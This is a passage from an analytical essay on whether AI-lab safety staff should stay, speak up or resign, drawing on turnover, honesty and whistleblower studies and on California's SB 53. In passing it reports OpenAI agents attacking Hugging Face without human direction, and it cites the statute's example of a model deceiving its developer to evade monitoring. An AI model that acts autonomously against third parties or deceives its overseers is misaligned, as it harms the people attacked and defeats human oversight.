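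Gizmodo reported that Greene told staff the backlash had been terrible for the company. This is unusually good evidence that the staff protest mattered, although academics and journalists had added to the backlash. Only about 5% of the more than 80,000 staff signed, so a protest can matter without majority support. But the contract was small compared with Google's other business, so the company lost little by giving it up. The Pentagon carried on with other suppliers, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

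OpenAI's employees used the same kind of pressure in November 2023 to restore their chief executive, Sam Altman, within five days of his dismissal on the 17th. The board had said he was not consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board reinstated him and resigned.

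Microsoft's job offer removed much of the financial risk that people usually take when they threaten to resign. OpenAI staff also had a strong reason to want the old leadership back, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. The board had not publicly accused Altman of being careless about safety, so signing the letter did not mean opposing caution. But the letter succeeded, and OpenAI lost its safety-focused directors as a result, which shows that staff can use their power to remove a restraint on their employer as well as to add one.

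Staff who stay can also have a quieter influence by helping outside investigators. Tomek Korbak, METR's contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni both worked inside the company on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders who receive millions of lines of logs need someone to explain what the systems were supposed to do and which records are missing. OpenAI had agreed to METR's investigation, so METR would probably have published something without the two men, but it is unknown whether it would have learned as much.

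METR's report then influenced people at other companies. Coxon resigned within days of reading it. Amodei made the attack one of his two reasons for slowing down, and linked to the report when he described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". If Korbak and Balesni improved the report, they had some influence on Coxon and Amodei without resigning or speaking in public. OpenAI dismissed them about five weeks after METR published it, for reasons still in dispute, so employees cannot always choose to stay.

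Even a careless company might benefit from a few safety staff. Without having to persuade its leaders to change course, they can look for precautions easy enough for busy colleagues to accept, keep records that an investigator may later need, and notice a dangerous result before anyone else does. The first few people matter most. If each of *n* reviewers has an independent chance *p* of noticing a problem, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When one reviewer leaves, that chance falls by *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is larger when *n* is smaller.

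Suppose *p*, the chance that one person notices the problem, is 20%. A team of two notices it 36% of the time, so losing one member lowers the chance by 16 percentage points. In a team of ten, losing one member lowers it only from 89.3% to 86.6%. On these invented figures, a researcher would catch far more problems by joining the small team at the careless company than the large team at a careful one.

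But the company also has to act on what the researcher finds. If the careless company fixes only one problem in ten, the extra person in the small team leads to 1.6 more fixes per hundred problems, compared with about 2.1 for the tenth member of the large team at a careful company that fixes eight in ten. The comparison changes again for problems that are cheap to fix. If the careless company fixes half of these, the extra person there leads to 8 more fixes per hundred, so a researcher there would do best to concentrate on them. This is the strongest argument for staying, but it hardly applies to someone whose main worry is a danger that the company could avoid only by delaying its most valuable model.

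### The dissenter who never resigns

Hirschman was suspicious of people who stay inside an organisation they think is doing harm. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* he discussed officials in President Lyndon Johnson's government who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign in protest. He drew on former official James Thomson's account of how the government "domesticated" its doubters. George Ball, a senior diplomat, became the official devil's advocate, and his colleagues asked him from time to time to argue against escalation. The war continued, but the arrangement let Ball feel that he had fought for what was right and let his colleagues feel that they had listened to the other side.

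Because everyone knew what Ball would say, they could discount it in advance. Yudkowsky had suggested that an outspoken dissenter makes milder critics look reasonable. Both effects can occur in the same meeting, since colleagues might ignore the dissenter's objections and still feel more comfortable raising smaller ones. To find out whether a company has domesticated its critics, an outsider would need to see how often it changed decisions they opposed, rather than how often managers invited them to speak.

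Officials who stayed could always justify it, because the more reckless the policy became, the more the government seemed to need sensible people inside it. Hirschman thought this made it easy for people to present ambition as duty, even to themselves. AI researchers can similarly reason that a careful employer gives them no cause to leave and a careless one needs them more. This reasoning leads to staying whatever the employer does, so it cannot help anyone decide. Researchers who take it seriously could write down in advance which decisions would make them resign, and show the list to a friend who would hold them to it.

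Anthropic let Hubinger, one of its senior researchers, say publicly in his reply to Coxon that its industry might kill everyone, which suggests that staff there can speak freely. But Anthropic's chief executive also largely agreed with Coxon, so Hubinger may have risked very little. His statement informed the public, but it would take evidence from inside the company to tell whether he also changes Anthropic's decisions.

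People who stay can also do useful work without persuading their managers. Neel Nanda, who signed *A Right to Warn* under his own name, still works at Google DeepMind, according to AIWI. He leads its mechanistic interpretability team and has mentored 50 junior researchers. Their work could make models safer even if DeepMind ignored everything he said about its plans. His case also shows that a public critic can keep his job, although the letter was mostly about OpenAI, so Google had less reason to resent it.

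### What each course needs

Staying and leaving call on many of the same resources, but each uses them differently.

| Resource | For someone who stays | For someone who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | Colleagues who will object too, and a manager who can change the decision | Reporters and lawmakers, and ideally former colleagues who will confirm the claims |
| Information | Current, but often confidential | Easier to discuss if it is not confidential, but soon out of date |
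| Credibility | Comes from doing good work, though the employer pays for it | Comes partly from what the person gave up, though a new employer may benefit |
| A company that fears losing staff | Makes managers take a threat to resign seriously | Makes managers worry about who will go next |

Allies help most when some are inside the company and others are outside it. Coxon's claim about his colleagues was more convincing because Hubinger confirmed it, and METR, an outside group, probably benefited from Korbak's inside knowledge in its investigation. This may be why Coxon did not simply urge other researchers to resign. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he asked them to "call for different conditions" and suggested that competitors might need a formal agreement or a temporary ban on some advances.

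Staying at a company does not guarantee access to information. Wiblin describes how Anthropic privately promoted a draft federal law that would have made it very hard for the government to halt a dangerous training run. He says the way it did this made it difficult for insiders or outsiders to object. After the draft leaked, critics attacked it online, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better, and the company said it would rewrite the part that would override state laws. An employee who hadn't heard of the draft would have had no more chance to stop it than a member of the public.

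A leaver's credibility depends partly on money. Kokotajlo was willing to lose most of his family's wealth, which suggests he believed what he said. Coxon gave up less, since he had been at Anthropic for only four months, though he would have kept some of its equity if he had stayed two more. His remaining equity was in OpenAI, which he also accused of gambling with people's lives, so his warning was not in his financial interest. Giving up money shows that someone is sincere, but it is no evidence that they are right about the danger.

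Employees who resign can no longer withhold their work, so any pressure they still put on the company comes from the chance that others will follow. Wiblin credits companies' fear of further resignations for much of their willingness to listen. He wants staff to object more, so he has reason to stress the cases where objecting worked, but his explanation matches what happened at Google in 2018 and at OpenAI in 2023.

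Companies may fear resignations less as AI does more of the research. Amodei believes progress is already speeding up because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI, and Deutscher notes Anthropic's report that Claude completed an AI research experiment with minimal human input. A company that can get research done without people has less need to keep them happy. It would also have fewer employees who could notice a problem and report it.

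Automation could weaken or strengthen any one researcher's position. Suppose a researcher produces one unit of work a month and takes six months to replace, so the company loses six units if she leaves. If AI agents can do half of her work without her, the company loses only three units, which weakens her position. But if she directs agents that triple her output, and nobody else can direct them, it loses 18 units, which greatly strengthens her position. Within one company, a few researchers could become much harder to replace while most become easier to replace.

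Lambert expects people to remain important for longer than many insiders do. He thinks people who predict self-improving AI underrate how much building a model still depends on humans, including for their intuition and to allocate scarce resources. If he is right, staff will keep much of their bargaining power for years. If Amodei's account of the speed-up is more accurate, employees who save their threat to resign for a more important moment may find that it no longer worries anyone.

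The same trend gives safety staff a reason to stay, because the most dangerous systems may not have been built yet and somebody will need to examine them. Embedded evaluators could do some of that work even if the company did not need their labour, but they would depend on the company continuing to let them in unless a law required it to.

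## What studies of other workforces have measured

No published study has measured how worried an AI company's staff are and then tracked which of them left. The nearest evidence comes from studies of US civil servants after a change of president, students offered distasteful jobs in laboratory experiments, financial advisers who lost their jobs for misconduct, and whistleblowers in other industries. None of these groups closely resembles a team of AI researchers, but the studies measured things that people arguing about AI companies have had to assume, such as how much faster people leave when they disagree with their leaders.

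### Civil servants under a new president

The US federal government is useful for studying disagreement with leaders because its leaders change on a fixed date, for reasons that no single employee controls. An official who joined the Environmental Protection Agency to tighten pollution rules may end up working for people elected on a promise to loosen them. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, used the records of about 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011 to see whether such officials leave. They excluded political appointees, nearly all of whom leave when a new president arrives, and their data did not cover the Department of Defense.

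The study used expert ratings of each agency as liberal, conservative or neither. A liberal agency under a Republican president counted as mismatched, as did a conservative agency under a Democrat. The study compared departure rates, allowing for differences in age, education, length of service, occupation, agency and local unemployment.

The effect of a new president on departures depended on rank. Among the career members of the Senior Executive Service, about 7,000 managers who work just below the political appointees, 7.7% normally left each year. In a president's first year 9.3% left, or about 110 more people. Among supervisors in general, the increase was only 0.2 percentage points. Experienced staff in the grades just below the senior executives were slightly less likely to leave than in other years, though the paper's text and table give different figures for the size of the drop.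 Bolton and colleagues suggest that some of them were waiting to apply for the jobs their superiors had left.

Working in a mismatched agency also mattered most for senior executives, and mostly at the start of a presidency. In a president's third year, executives in mismatched agencies were 22% more likely to leave than those elsewhere. In a second term, they were less likely to leave. One possible explanation is that the people who minded most had already left and their replacements got on better with the administration. If so, evaporative cooling had already changed the group by the time the departure rate looked normal. Another is that political appointees came to trust the career staff more over time, which could have happened without any change in the group.

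Bolton and colleagues also studied a rough parallel to marginalisation, which is working at an agency the president gives low priority. They judged priority by how much of each State of the Union address concerned the agency's area of policy. Over three years without a change of president, about 19.8% of senior executives left an agency that was a high priority and not mismatched. With a new president, a mismatch and a low priority, this rose to 25.9%. The mismatch accounted for 2.8 points of the increase, the low priority for 1.9 and the new president for 1.4. Being ignored therefore seems to have driven out about two-thirds as many people as being opposed, although low-priority agencies may also have had smaller budgets or duller work.

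There is also some evidence for Hirschman's condition that people need somewhere better to go. When local unemployment was five percentage points higher, the share of senior executives who left each year was about 1.5 points lower, a change nearly as large as the 1.6 points that a new president added. AI researchers have had far more job offers than most civil servants, so the same disagreement would probably cause more of them to leave.

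A weakness of the study is that it measured the politics of agencies rather than of individual officials. It counts a conservative official at a liberal agency as mismatched under a Republican president, even if she welcomed the election result. The additional officials who left may have been those who disagreed most with the new president, or people of all opinions who expected budget cuts.

Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. They found a party affiliation, or the lack of one, for almost 2 million of the 2.9 million employees in their data. If a president's opponents tended to leave or stopped applying, the share of Democrats should have fallen under Republican presidents and risen under Democratic ones.

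The share of political appointees who were Democrats moved between about 80% and about 30%, depending on the president's party. The share among career civil servants hardly changed. They were 0.2 percentage points less likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president, whereas filtering would have made them more likely to be Democrats.

Senior positions showed signs of political selection. New senior executives were 5.7% more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president and 10.1% more likely to be Republicans under a Republican one. Departures of senior executives also rose in the last three months of the Obama administration. Bolton and colleagues also found that politics affected careers mainly in the highest ranks.

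Spenkuch and colleagues give two reasons why most civil servants stay. A long government career may be worth a few years under a president they dislike, and some hope to influence policy from inside. Unvested equity and the chance to object before a launch give AI staff similar reasons to stay. But most civil servants have strong legal protection against dismissal, and they know when the next election is, while AI researchers who have lost faith in a chief executive don't know when a new one might take over.

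Party registration is also a crude measure because it doesn't show how committed someone is. The filtering view predicts that the most committed people leave first, but an agency could replace all its passionate Democrats with lukewarm ones and still have the same share of Democrats. The study is strong evidence against a large political purge of the ordinary civil service, but much weaker evidence against a loss of its most committed members.

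### Staying and doing the job less well

Spenkuch and colleagues also looked at how well people worked when they disagreed with the president. They chose procurement officers, who buy goods and services for the government, because these officers' results are easy to compare. The data covered 15,187 officers and about 1.08 million contracts between 2004 and 2019.

The study compared the same officers under different presidents, so differences between the people who left and the people who stayed cannot explain the results. When the president belonged to the other party, cost overruns on an officer's contracts rose by about one percentage point of the contracts' initial value, which is about 6% of the average overrun of 18.6%.

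The effect was concentrated in contracts worth at least $25,000, which tend to be complex and to depend more on the officer's effort. The extra overrun was 1.8 points on these contracts and 0.4 points on smaller ones, where it could easily have been chance. Spenkuch and colleagues found no evidence that officers did worse because their new bosses gave them harder contracts. The effect remained when they compared officers in the same department and year.

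The researchers think the cause was probably morale. In a large government survey, officials reported working harder and identifying more with their organisation's mission when their own party held the White House. People may remember or describe their effort inaccurately, but the contract data show the same pattern.

People who stay can put in less effort without changing what they believe or say. A safety researcher who no longer trusts her company's leaders might run the required tests but not an extra one. She would still be employed and as worried as before, and she might speak as freely as ever, so neither a count of resignations nor a survey of beliefs would detect the lost effort.

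The opposite could happen at an AI company, where a researcher who thinks her employer is careless may work harder because she believes her tests are the last protection against a disaster. Most procurement officers have no such reason to work harder under a president they dislike.

### Who takes work that others refuse

People can also disagree with an organisation by never joining it. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, tested whether jobs that most people consider immoral attract less scrupulous workers and pay more. (This Schneider is an economist, not the psychologist behind the attraction, selection and attrition model.)

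Researchers asked people in Switzerland to rate how immoral it was to work in various industries, such as weapons manufacturing and tobacco wholesaling, and compared the ratings with wages from a national survey. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 7% to 15% more per hour, depending on which industries the researchers included and who rated them. These estimates adjust for workers' age, experience and other factors, but industries with bad reputations could still differ from others in ways the data missed.

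To rule out such differences, the researchers created a small labour market in a laboratory with 240 participants. Each participant first played a game in which lying about a die roll earned more money but could hurt both another person and a charity. About 27.5% lied for their own gain, and the researchers treated the rest as having stronger moral concerns.

Groups of six then competed for jobs over 15 rounds by naming the lowest wage they would accept. In some groups, the job was to give a client honest advice. In the others, it was to give false advice that would cost the client money and reduce a donation for treating children with malaria. The computer showed everyone's photograph along with the jobs they had taken, so nobody could do the work in secret.

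Nearly everyone applied for the honest job, and people who had lied in the game were no more or less likely to get it. Those who had lied applied for the dishonest job 90.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the others. More than a fifth of the people with stronger moral concerns never applied for it. Because fewer people were willing to do it, the dishonest job paid about 1.5 to 3 Swiss francs more per round, a large premium over the honest job's expected wage of about 2.90 francs. The gap in application rates did not shrink as people watched others earn the money they had turned down.

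In a typical round of the dishonest market, about 50% of the people with stronger moral concerns had work, compared with 76% of the rest. If people with stronger moral concerns made up 72.5% of applicants, as they did in the whole sample, they would make up about 63% of those hired, which is noticeably lower but still a majority.

A second experiment bears directly on whether cautious people should join a careless company. This time the number of harmful jobs was fixed, so refusing one prevented no harm. The job involved spreading a false statement about gun deaths and moving money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which opposes stricter gun laws. Workers could give up 0.20 francs of their own money to reduce the transfer from 0.60 francs to 0.40.

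Participants with stronger moral concerns were reluctant to take this job, even though someone who cared only about results should have wanted it in order to limit the damage. Schneider and colleagues conclude that these participants disliked taking part in the harmful work itself. If safety researchers feel the same way, the argument that a careless company needs them more will persuade fewer of them than its logic suggests.

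Unexpectedly, the workers who took the harmful job paid to reduce the harm more often than people in a matching beneficial job paid to increase the good. The researchers could not fully explain this, but the harmful job's higher wages may have made generosity easier to afford. A company that attracts less scrupulous people will therefore not always get less scrupulous behaviour, at least when precautions cost little.

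These experiments used jobs that nearly everyone would consider dishonest, and the sums at stake were small. Many people, by contrast, join AI companies believing they will make the technology safer. A closer comparison might be a well-known technology company after a scandal. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2019 news report that Facebook struggled to attract top candidates after the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. But one news report cannot show whether the candidates who stayed away were more scrupulous than those who accepted.

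### Dishonesty and the wish for a government job

Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, asked a similar question about government jobs in India, where some posts offer opportunities for corruption. They asked 669 final-year university students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times and report the numbers, and paid them more for higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but about 34% of the students reported totals above a level that an honest player had only a 1% chance of exceeding.

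The students with suspiciously high totals were 6.3% more likely to want a government job. Students who behaved less generously in another game were also more likely to want one. The study measured only job preferences, so it shows who might apply but not whom the government would hire.

Because a game played for small sums might reveal little about real misconduct, Hanna and Wang gave the same test to 165 government nurses whose attendance other researchers had checked at random over two years. Nurses with above-average totals were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent. The connection is modest, but most laboratory studies of honesty don't compare their results with real misconduct.

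Direct questions worked less well than the die. The nurses' stated attitudes to bribery and success at work did not predict their absences or their scores in the game. An AI company that asks applicants whether they care about safety may have the same problem, because everyone can guess which answer it wants. Applicants' past choices, such as turning down a better-paid job for safety work, should be more informative.

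Hanna and Wang also tested whether choosing the most able applicants would make the problem worse, and found that it would make little difference. This is mildly reassuring for companies that hire mainly on technical skill, but the finding may not carry over to concern about AI, which is different from honesty. The most skilled AI researchers may have thought either more or less about the dangers than most.

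The direction of such sorting seems to depend on the employer's reputation. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues ran a similar dice experiment in Denmark, where there is very little corruption, and found that the more honest students preferred public service (*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, 2019). If applicants respond to what they think an employer is like, an AI company with a reputation for punishing its critics would attract fewer of them, and one with a reputation for caution would attract more, even if both reputations were wrong.

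### Where dismissed people go

Employers also differ in their willingness to hire people who have been dismissed. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) followed every registered financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About half of those with a new record of misconduct lost their jobs, and 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. They tended to go to firms that already employed more advisers with misconduct records.

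Dismissal in this industry therefore moved many people to employers that minded less about what they had done, which made firms more different from each other. The same could happen with safety researchers. If OpenAI dismisses someone for talking too freely to outside evaluators, Anthropic or METR may want to hire that person. The industry average would stay the same, but the difference between cautious and incautious employers would grow.

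The comparison with financial advisers is limited because most of the advisers had done something their customers had good reason to object to. Financial regulators also publish their disciplinary records, while AI has no public register, so a new employer has to choose between a company's account of a dismissal and the researcher's. Advisers who had broken the rules were about five times as likely as the average adviser to do so again, which gives an honest employer a reason to be careful about hiring someone whose dismissal remains unexplained.

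### Sameness within organisations

If employers attract and keep different sorts of people, each organisation's staff should resemble each other more than they resemble staff elsewhere. Benjamin Schneider, whose model makes this prediction, tested it with three colleagues in *Personality and Organizations* (1998) by comparing the personality test results of about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations. Managers in the same organisation resembled each other more than chance would predict, and this was also true when comparing organisations within the same industry.

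Adult personality changes slowly, so most of this similarity probably came from who joined and who left. But the researchers tested everyone only once, so they could not separate the effect of hiring from that of departures. With 13,000 people, even a very small difference between organisations can be statistically reliable. The test measured traits such as introversion, and people who share those traits can still disagree about AI.

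In *Enculturation Trajectories* (2018), Sameer Srivastava and colleagues analysed more than 10 million internal emails from a medium-sized technology company. They measured how closely each employee's writing style matched that of the colleagues they exchanged emails with, and how the match changed from month to month.

New recruits who were slow to adopt their colleagues' email style were more likely to lose their jobs, while employees who had adopted it and then drifted away were more likely to resign. Jan Leike may be an example of the second group, although no one has analysed his email.

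An employee can change their mind (within-person change) and then resign because of it (exit selection). A company that compared its staff only once a year could miss the first step, because a person who grew worried in March and left in June would appear only as a departure.

The study has the advantage of coming from a technology company. But writing style is at best an indirect sign of what people believe, and a researcher can write like her colleagues while disagreeing with them about the risks. Staff who knew their employer was running such an analysis might also choose their words more carefully.

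### Speaking up and then leaving

Speaking up and leaving can go together, although Hirschman treated them as alternatives. In *When Does Voice Lead to Exit? It Depends on Leadership* (2013), Elizabeth McClean, Ethan Burris and James Detert found that more speaking up in restaurants led to more departures only where managers were unable or unwilling to change things.

This result matters for companies that invite criticism without intending to act on it. An employee who raises a concern and sees nothing happen loses the hope that her managers would listen, so encouraging people to speak could make them leave sooner. However, restaurants have very high turnover, and their staff usually speak up about matters such as shifts and service that a manager could fix within a week. AI staff may be more patient with a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

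Many career officials who disagreed with the Reagan administration's new policies stayed and either argued against them or carried them out loyally, according to research by Marissa Golden that Bolton and colleagues cite. This is one reason low turnover among civil servants does not show that they have no objections.

In the 30 cases studied by Beri and Baker, at least 77% of the whistleblowers first reported while they still worked at the organisation. The first report went to someone inside it in half of the cases, but the last went to someone outside in at least 83%. This fits the idea that people go outside when nobody inside will listen. A list of famous cases would also tend to show this pattern, because concerns that managers quietly fix don't make the news.

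### How often whistleblowers suffer for it

The best-known estimate of retaliation comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, a 2010 study by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who revealed a fraud under their own names, 82% said that as a result they lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

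Beri and Baker's estimate of 57–67% is lower, but it covers more kinds of wrongdoing and its data end in 2020. Retaliation often did not include dismissal. They judged that 20–30% of the whistleblowers had unjustly lost their jobs and that 27–37% had suffered harassment. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% but helped those of 17–30%, for instance by making them well-known campaigners.

All 30 whistleblowers were well-known people whose reports had succeeded, so they were not a random sample of whistleblowers. Even a random sample of 30 would give imprecise figures, and the true retaliation rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 81%.

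The resulting bias could be very large. Suppose that 2,000 employees raise a serious concern and their employers punish 100 of them, or 5%. A punished employee makes a better news story, so suppose 25 of them become famous, compared with 19 of the other 1,900. A researcher who studied all 44 famous cases would find a retaliation rate of 57%, more than eleven times the true rate. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the rate can be high among known whistleblowers and low among everyone who raises a concern.

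Other errors lower the estimate. An employee whose manager threatens her after her first complaint may drop the matter and never appear on any list. Someone who loses influence slowly may not realise it is a punishment. Dyck and colleagues also relied on what employees alleged, which could raise the estimate, because some may have blamed a deserved dismissal on their disclosure.

Neither study provides a usable estimate of how often raising a concern at an AI company leads to punishment. Fraud is also clearly illegal, whereas most of the AI disputes concern lawful decisions about risk. An employer has more to lose when a crime is exposed, and so more reason to retaliate, but the law also gives the person who exposes it more protection.

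### The missing study of colleagues

The most important question for those who remain is how colleagues behave after an employer punishes a whistleblower. No study appears to have followed the colleagues of punished and unpunished whistleblowers and compared them. Beri and Baker collected some information about colleagues who had chosen not to report the same wrongdoing, but decided not to release it separately because it was too patchy.

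In their published data, at least 67% of the cases involved an organisation that had already had a whistleblower, and at least 53% involved one that later had another. Whatever happened to the earlier whistleblowers did not silence everyone permanently. But the typical organisation in the sample had more than 38,000 employees, so a new whistleblower could appear even if 99% of the staff had become too frightened to speak. Some organisations may also have had repeated whistleblowing because there was more wrongdoing to report.

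The procurement study comes closest to measuring how a change in leadership affects people who keep their jobs. It does not measure the effect of fear, because the officers had not seen anyone suffer for speaking up. The claim that punishing one critic silences others therefore rests on theory, interviews and what people say would deter them, and the size of the effect is unknown.

### What effects of this size would do to an AI company

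The clearest evidence for selection comes from the hiring and departures of senior civil servants, the Swiss laboratory study and the study of Indian students. The similarity of managers' personalities supports it less directly. The best evidence of changed behaviour comes from the work of procurement officers. The email study found both selection and changed behaviour. The party affiliation of ordinary civil servants is evidence that strong disagreement can last for years without much selection.

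In the earlier example of a company with highly concerned staff, concerned staff left three times as fast as everyone else. The largest such gap that Bolton and colleagues found among senior executives in any year was 22%. In the laboratory experiment on entry, the more scrupulous people had work in the dishonest market about 65% as often as the others. The table shows what share of a company's staff would eventually be concerned with gaps of these sizes, if 20% of its potential recruits were concerned and other staff left at 10% a year.

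| Assumption | Company of constant size | Company that doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| No difference in leaving or joining | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Concerned staff leave 22% faster | 17.0% | 19.7% |
| Concerned people join 65% as often | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Both of these | 11.8% | 13.8% |
| Earlier example: concerned staff leave three times as fast | 7.7% | 17.5% |

With gaps like these, the share of concerned staff depends more on who joins than on who leaves, and at a company that doubles every year it depends almost entirely on who joins. That share could fall from a fifth of the company to about an eighth, which is a significant change, but it would take years and would still leave hundreds of concerned people at a company the size of OpenAI.

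The figures could easily be too high. The 22% gap lasted only part of a presidency, and the laboratory job was far more obviously wrong than most work at an AI company. A person who would refuse to deceive a children's charity may be willing to work on safety, or even on a chatbot, at a company whose plans she dislikes.

The civil service figures could also be too low for AI safety staff, particularly for departures. By Daniel Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI lost about 14 of its 30 AGI safety staff in eight months, or about 61% a year. Senior civil servants left at a rate of 9.3% in the first year of a new presidency. Even if Kokotajlo's count is off by several people, OpenAI's rate is far higher than any in the civil service data. AI researchers have rich competitors trying to hire them, no legal right to keep their jobs through a change of policy, and in some cases enough money never to work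 again. Civil servants have that legal protection but lack the competing offers and the wealth, so they are likely to show the least selection that a serious disagreement can produce.

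## Laws and company rules meant to protect those who speak

AI researchers in California rarely have the legal protection against dismissal that helps career civil servants outlast a president they dislike. A private employer there can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not illegal. Whistleblower laws make more reasons illegal, and AI companies have also promised measures such as anonymous hotlines and access for outside evaluators.

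A rule that makes speaking safer should mainly lead more of the remaining staff to speak up. A rule that makes dismissal more expensive keeps outspoken people in their jobs, though it may also make a company warier of hiring them. A rule that makes leaving cheaper strengthens a threat to resign, but it can also lead the most worried staff to leave sooner.

### What California protects

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code bars employers in every industry from punishing employees for reporting what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, either to a government agency or to someone in the company with the authority to deal with it. This gave AI safety staff limited protection, because most of the dangers they worried about did not involve breaking the law.

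California tried to address this with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with extra duties for "large" developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed the computing threshold by late January. Others have probably passed it since.

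The act protects staff who report a danger even if nobody has broken the law, but only if their job involves "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Most of the kinds of incident it covers involve actual harm, such as injuries after a company loses control of a model. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* also lists a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. LawAI thinks the job requirement could cover everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

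The danger must be a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also cause the harm by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without human direction, but an employee who had predicted the attack would have been protected only if they also had good reason to expect harm on that scale.

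Staff may find it easier to report a breach of the act's other rules. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and they may not make materially false statements about that risk. Breaking these rules is illegal, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it to the state, whatever their job. A researcher who thinks a safety report is misleading can therefore report it without estimating how many people might die. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that a company could ignore its own safety policy without breaking any law, but that is no longer generally true for large developers in California.

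SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally. The company must update the person each month on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. The updates could counter the belief that speaking up is pointless. But LawAI notes that staff need only good faith to use the channel, while they need "reasonable cause" for their belief to be protected from retaliation. A person could therefore use the channel properly, have their identity leak, and be left without a claim under SB 53 if the company retaliated. The act also does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify an anonymous reporter.

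Dismissing a whistleblower may not cost a company much. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Lawyers disagree about how much the employee could recover. LawAI expects that a successful plaintiff could get damages. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the act does not specify compensation or back pay. The act does let courts award legal fees, and Luskin adds that employees may still have an ordinary claim for wrongful dismissal, which would make the omission less serious.

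She also points out that SB 53 allows agreements that send disputes to private arbitration. If a researcher won in arbitration, her colleagues might never find out and so keep believing that speaking up had ended her career.

One part of the act deals directly with the staff who remain. An employee can ask a court for a temporary order against the employer, and the court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to grant it, according to the text published by FindLaw. The employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the order stays in force during an appeal. If a judge quickly reinstated a dismissed researcher, her colleagues might be less afraid to speak up.

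### A dismissal over contact with an evaluator

This invented case resembles the October dispute at OpenAI, the facts of which remain contested. A safety researcher in California tells her manager that a new model's reasoning has become hard to monitor and that the company's safety report hides this. She then discusses the problem with an outside evaluator on a messaging app the company has not approved. The company fires her, citing the messages as its reason.

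The law covers complaints to a manager, so hers is protected if she had reasonable cause to believe that the safety report was materially false about catastrophic risk, or that the model posed such a risk. A model that is hard to monitor does not automatically pose a catastrophic risk. To rely on the second ground, she would have to connect the problem to something like the model escaping the company's control.

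Her messages to the evaluator are much harder to defend. SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. An outside evaluator is none of these, even if the company invited it in. Section 1102.5 does not protect the messages either, unless the evaluator is acting for a public body.

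In court, she must show that her complaint to the manager more likely than not contributed to her dismissal, though it need not have been the main reason. She might also bring a retaliation claim under section 98.6 of the Labor Code, an option mentioned in the law firm Debevoise's guide for employers, *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). Under that section, courts presume retaliation if the employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected report, but the employer can rebut the presumption. If a safety researcher raises concerns every week, any dismissal will fall within 90 days of a report. The presumption therefore helps safety staff more than most employees, even though the timing of their dismissals is weaker evidence of retaliation.

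If she succeeds, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate, independent reason. This is a higher standard than the "more likely than not" of most civil cases. Courts don't give it a number, but suppose it means 75%, and that the company dismissed two of three employees who broke the same messaging rule but had never complained. A judge who relied only on this record would put the chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway at about 67%, so the company would lose, though it would have won under the ordinary standard.

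The confidentiality rules still leave the company with a strong defence. The law does not protect her messages to the evaluator, so the company can openly say it dismissed her for sending them. She would have to argue that it tolerated similar messages from people who had not complained.

An employee generally has three years to sue under section 1102.5. A court might issue a temporary order within weeks, but a case that goes to trial often takes more than a year. By the time she wins, the company may have released several newer models, and her old team may have learned to work without her.

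She would have been safer taking the same information to the Attorney General. Federal law also lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. But LawAI says the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene where nobody has broken the law, and that the office needs more specialised expertise. An evaluator like METR might understand her evidence much sooner, but the law doesn't protect her if she sends it there.

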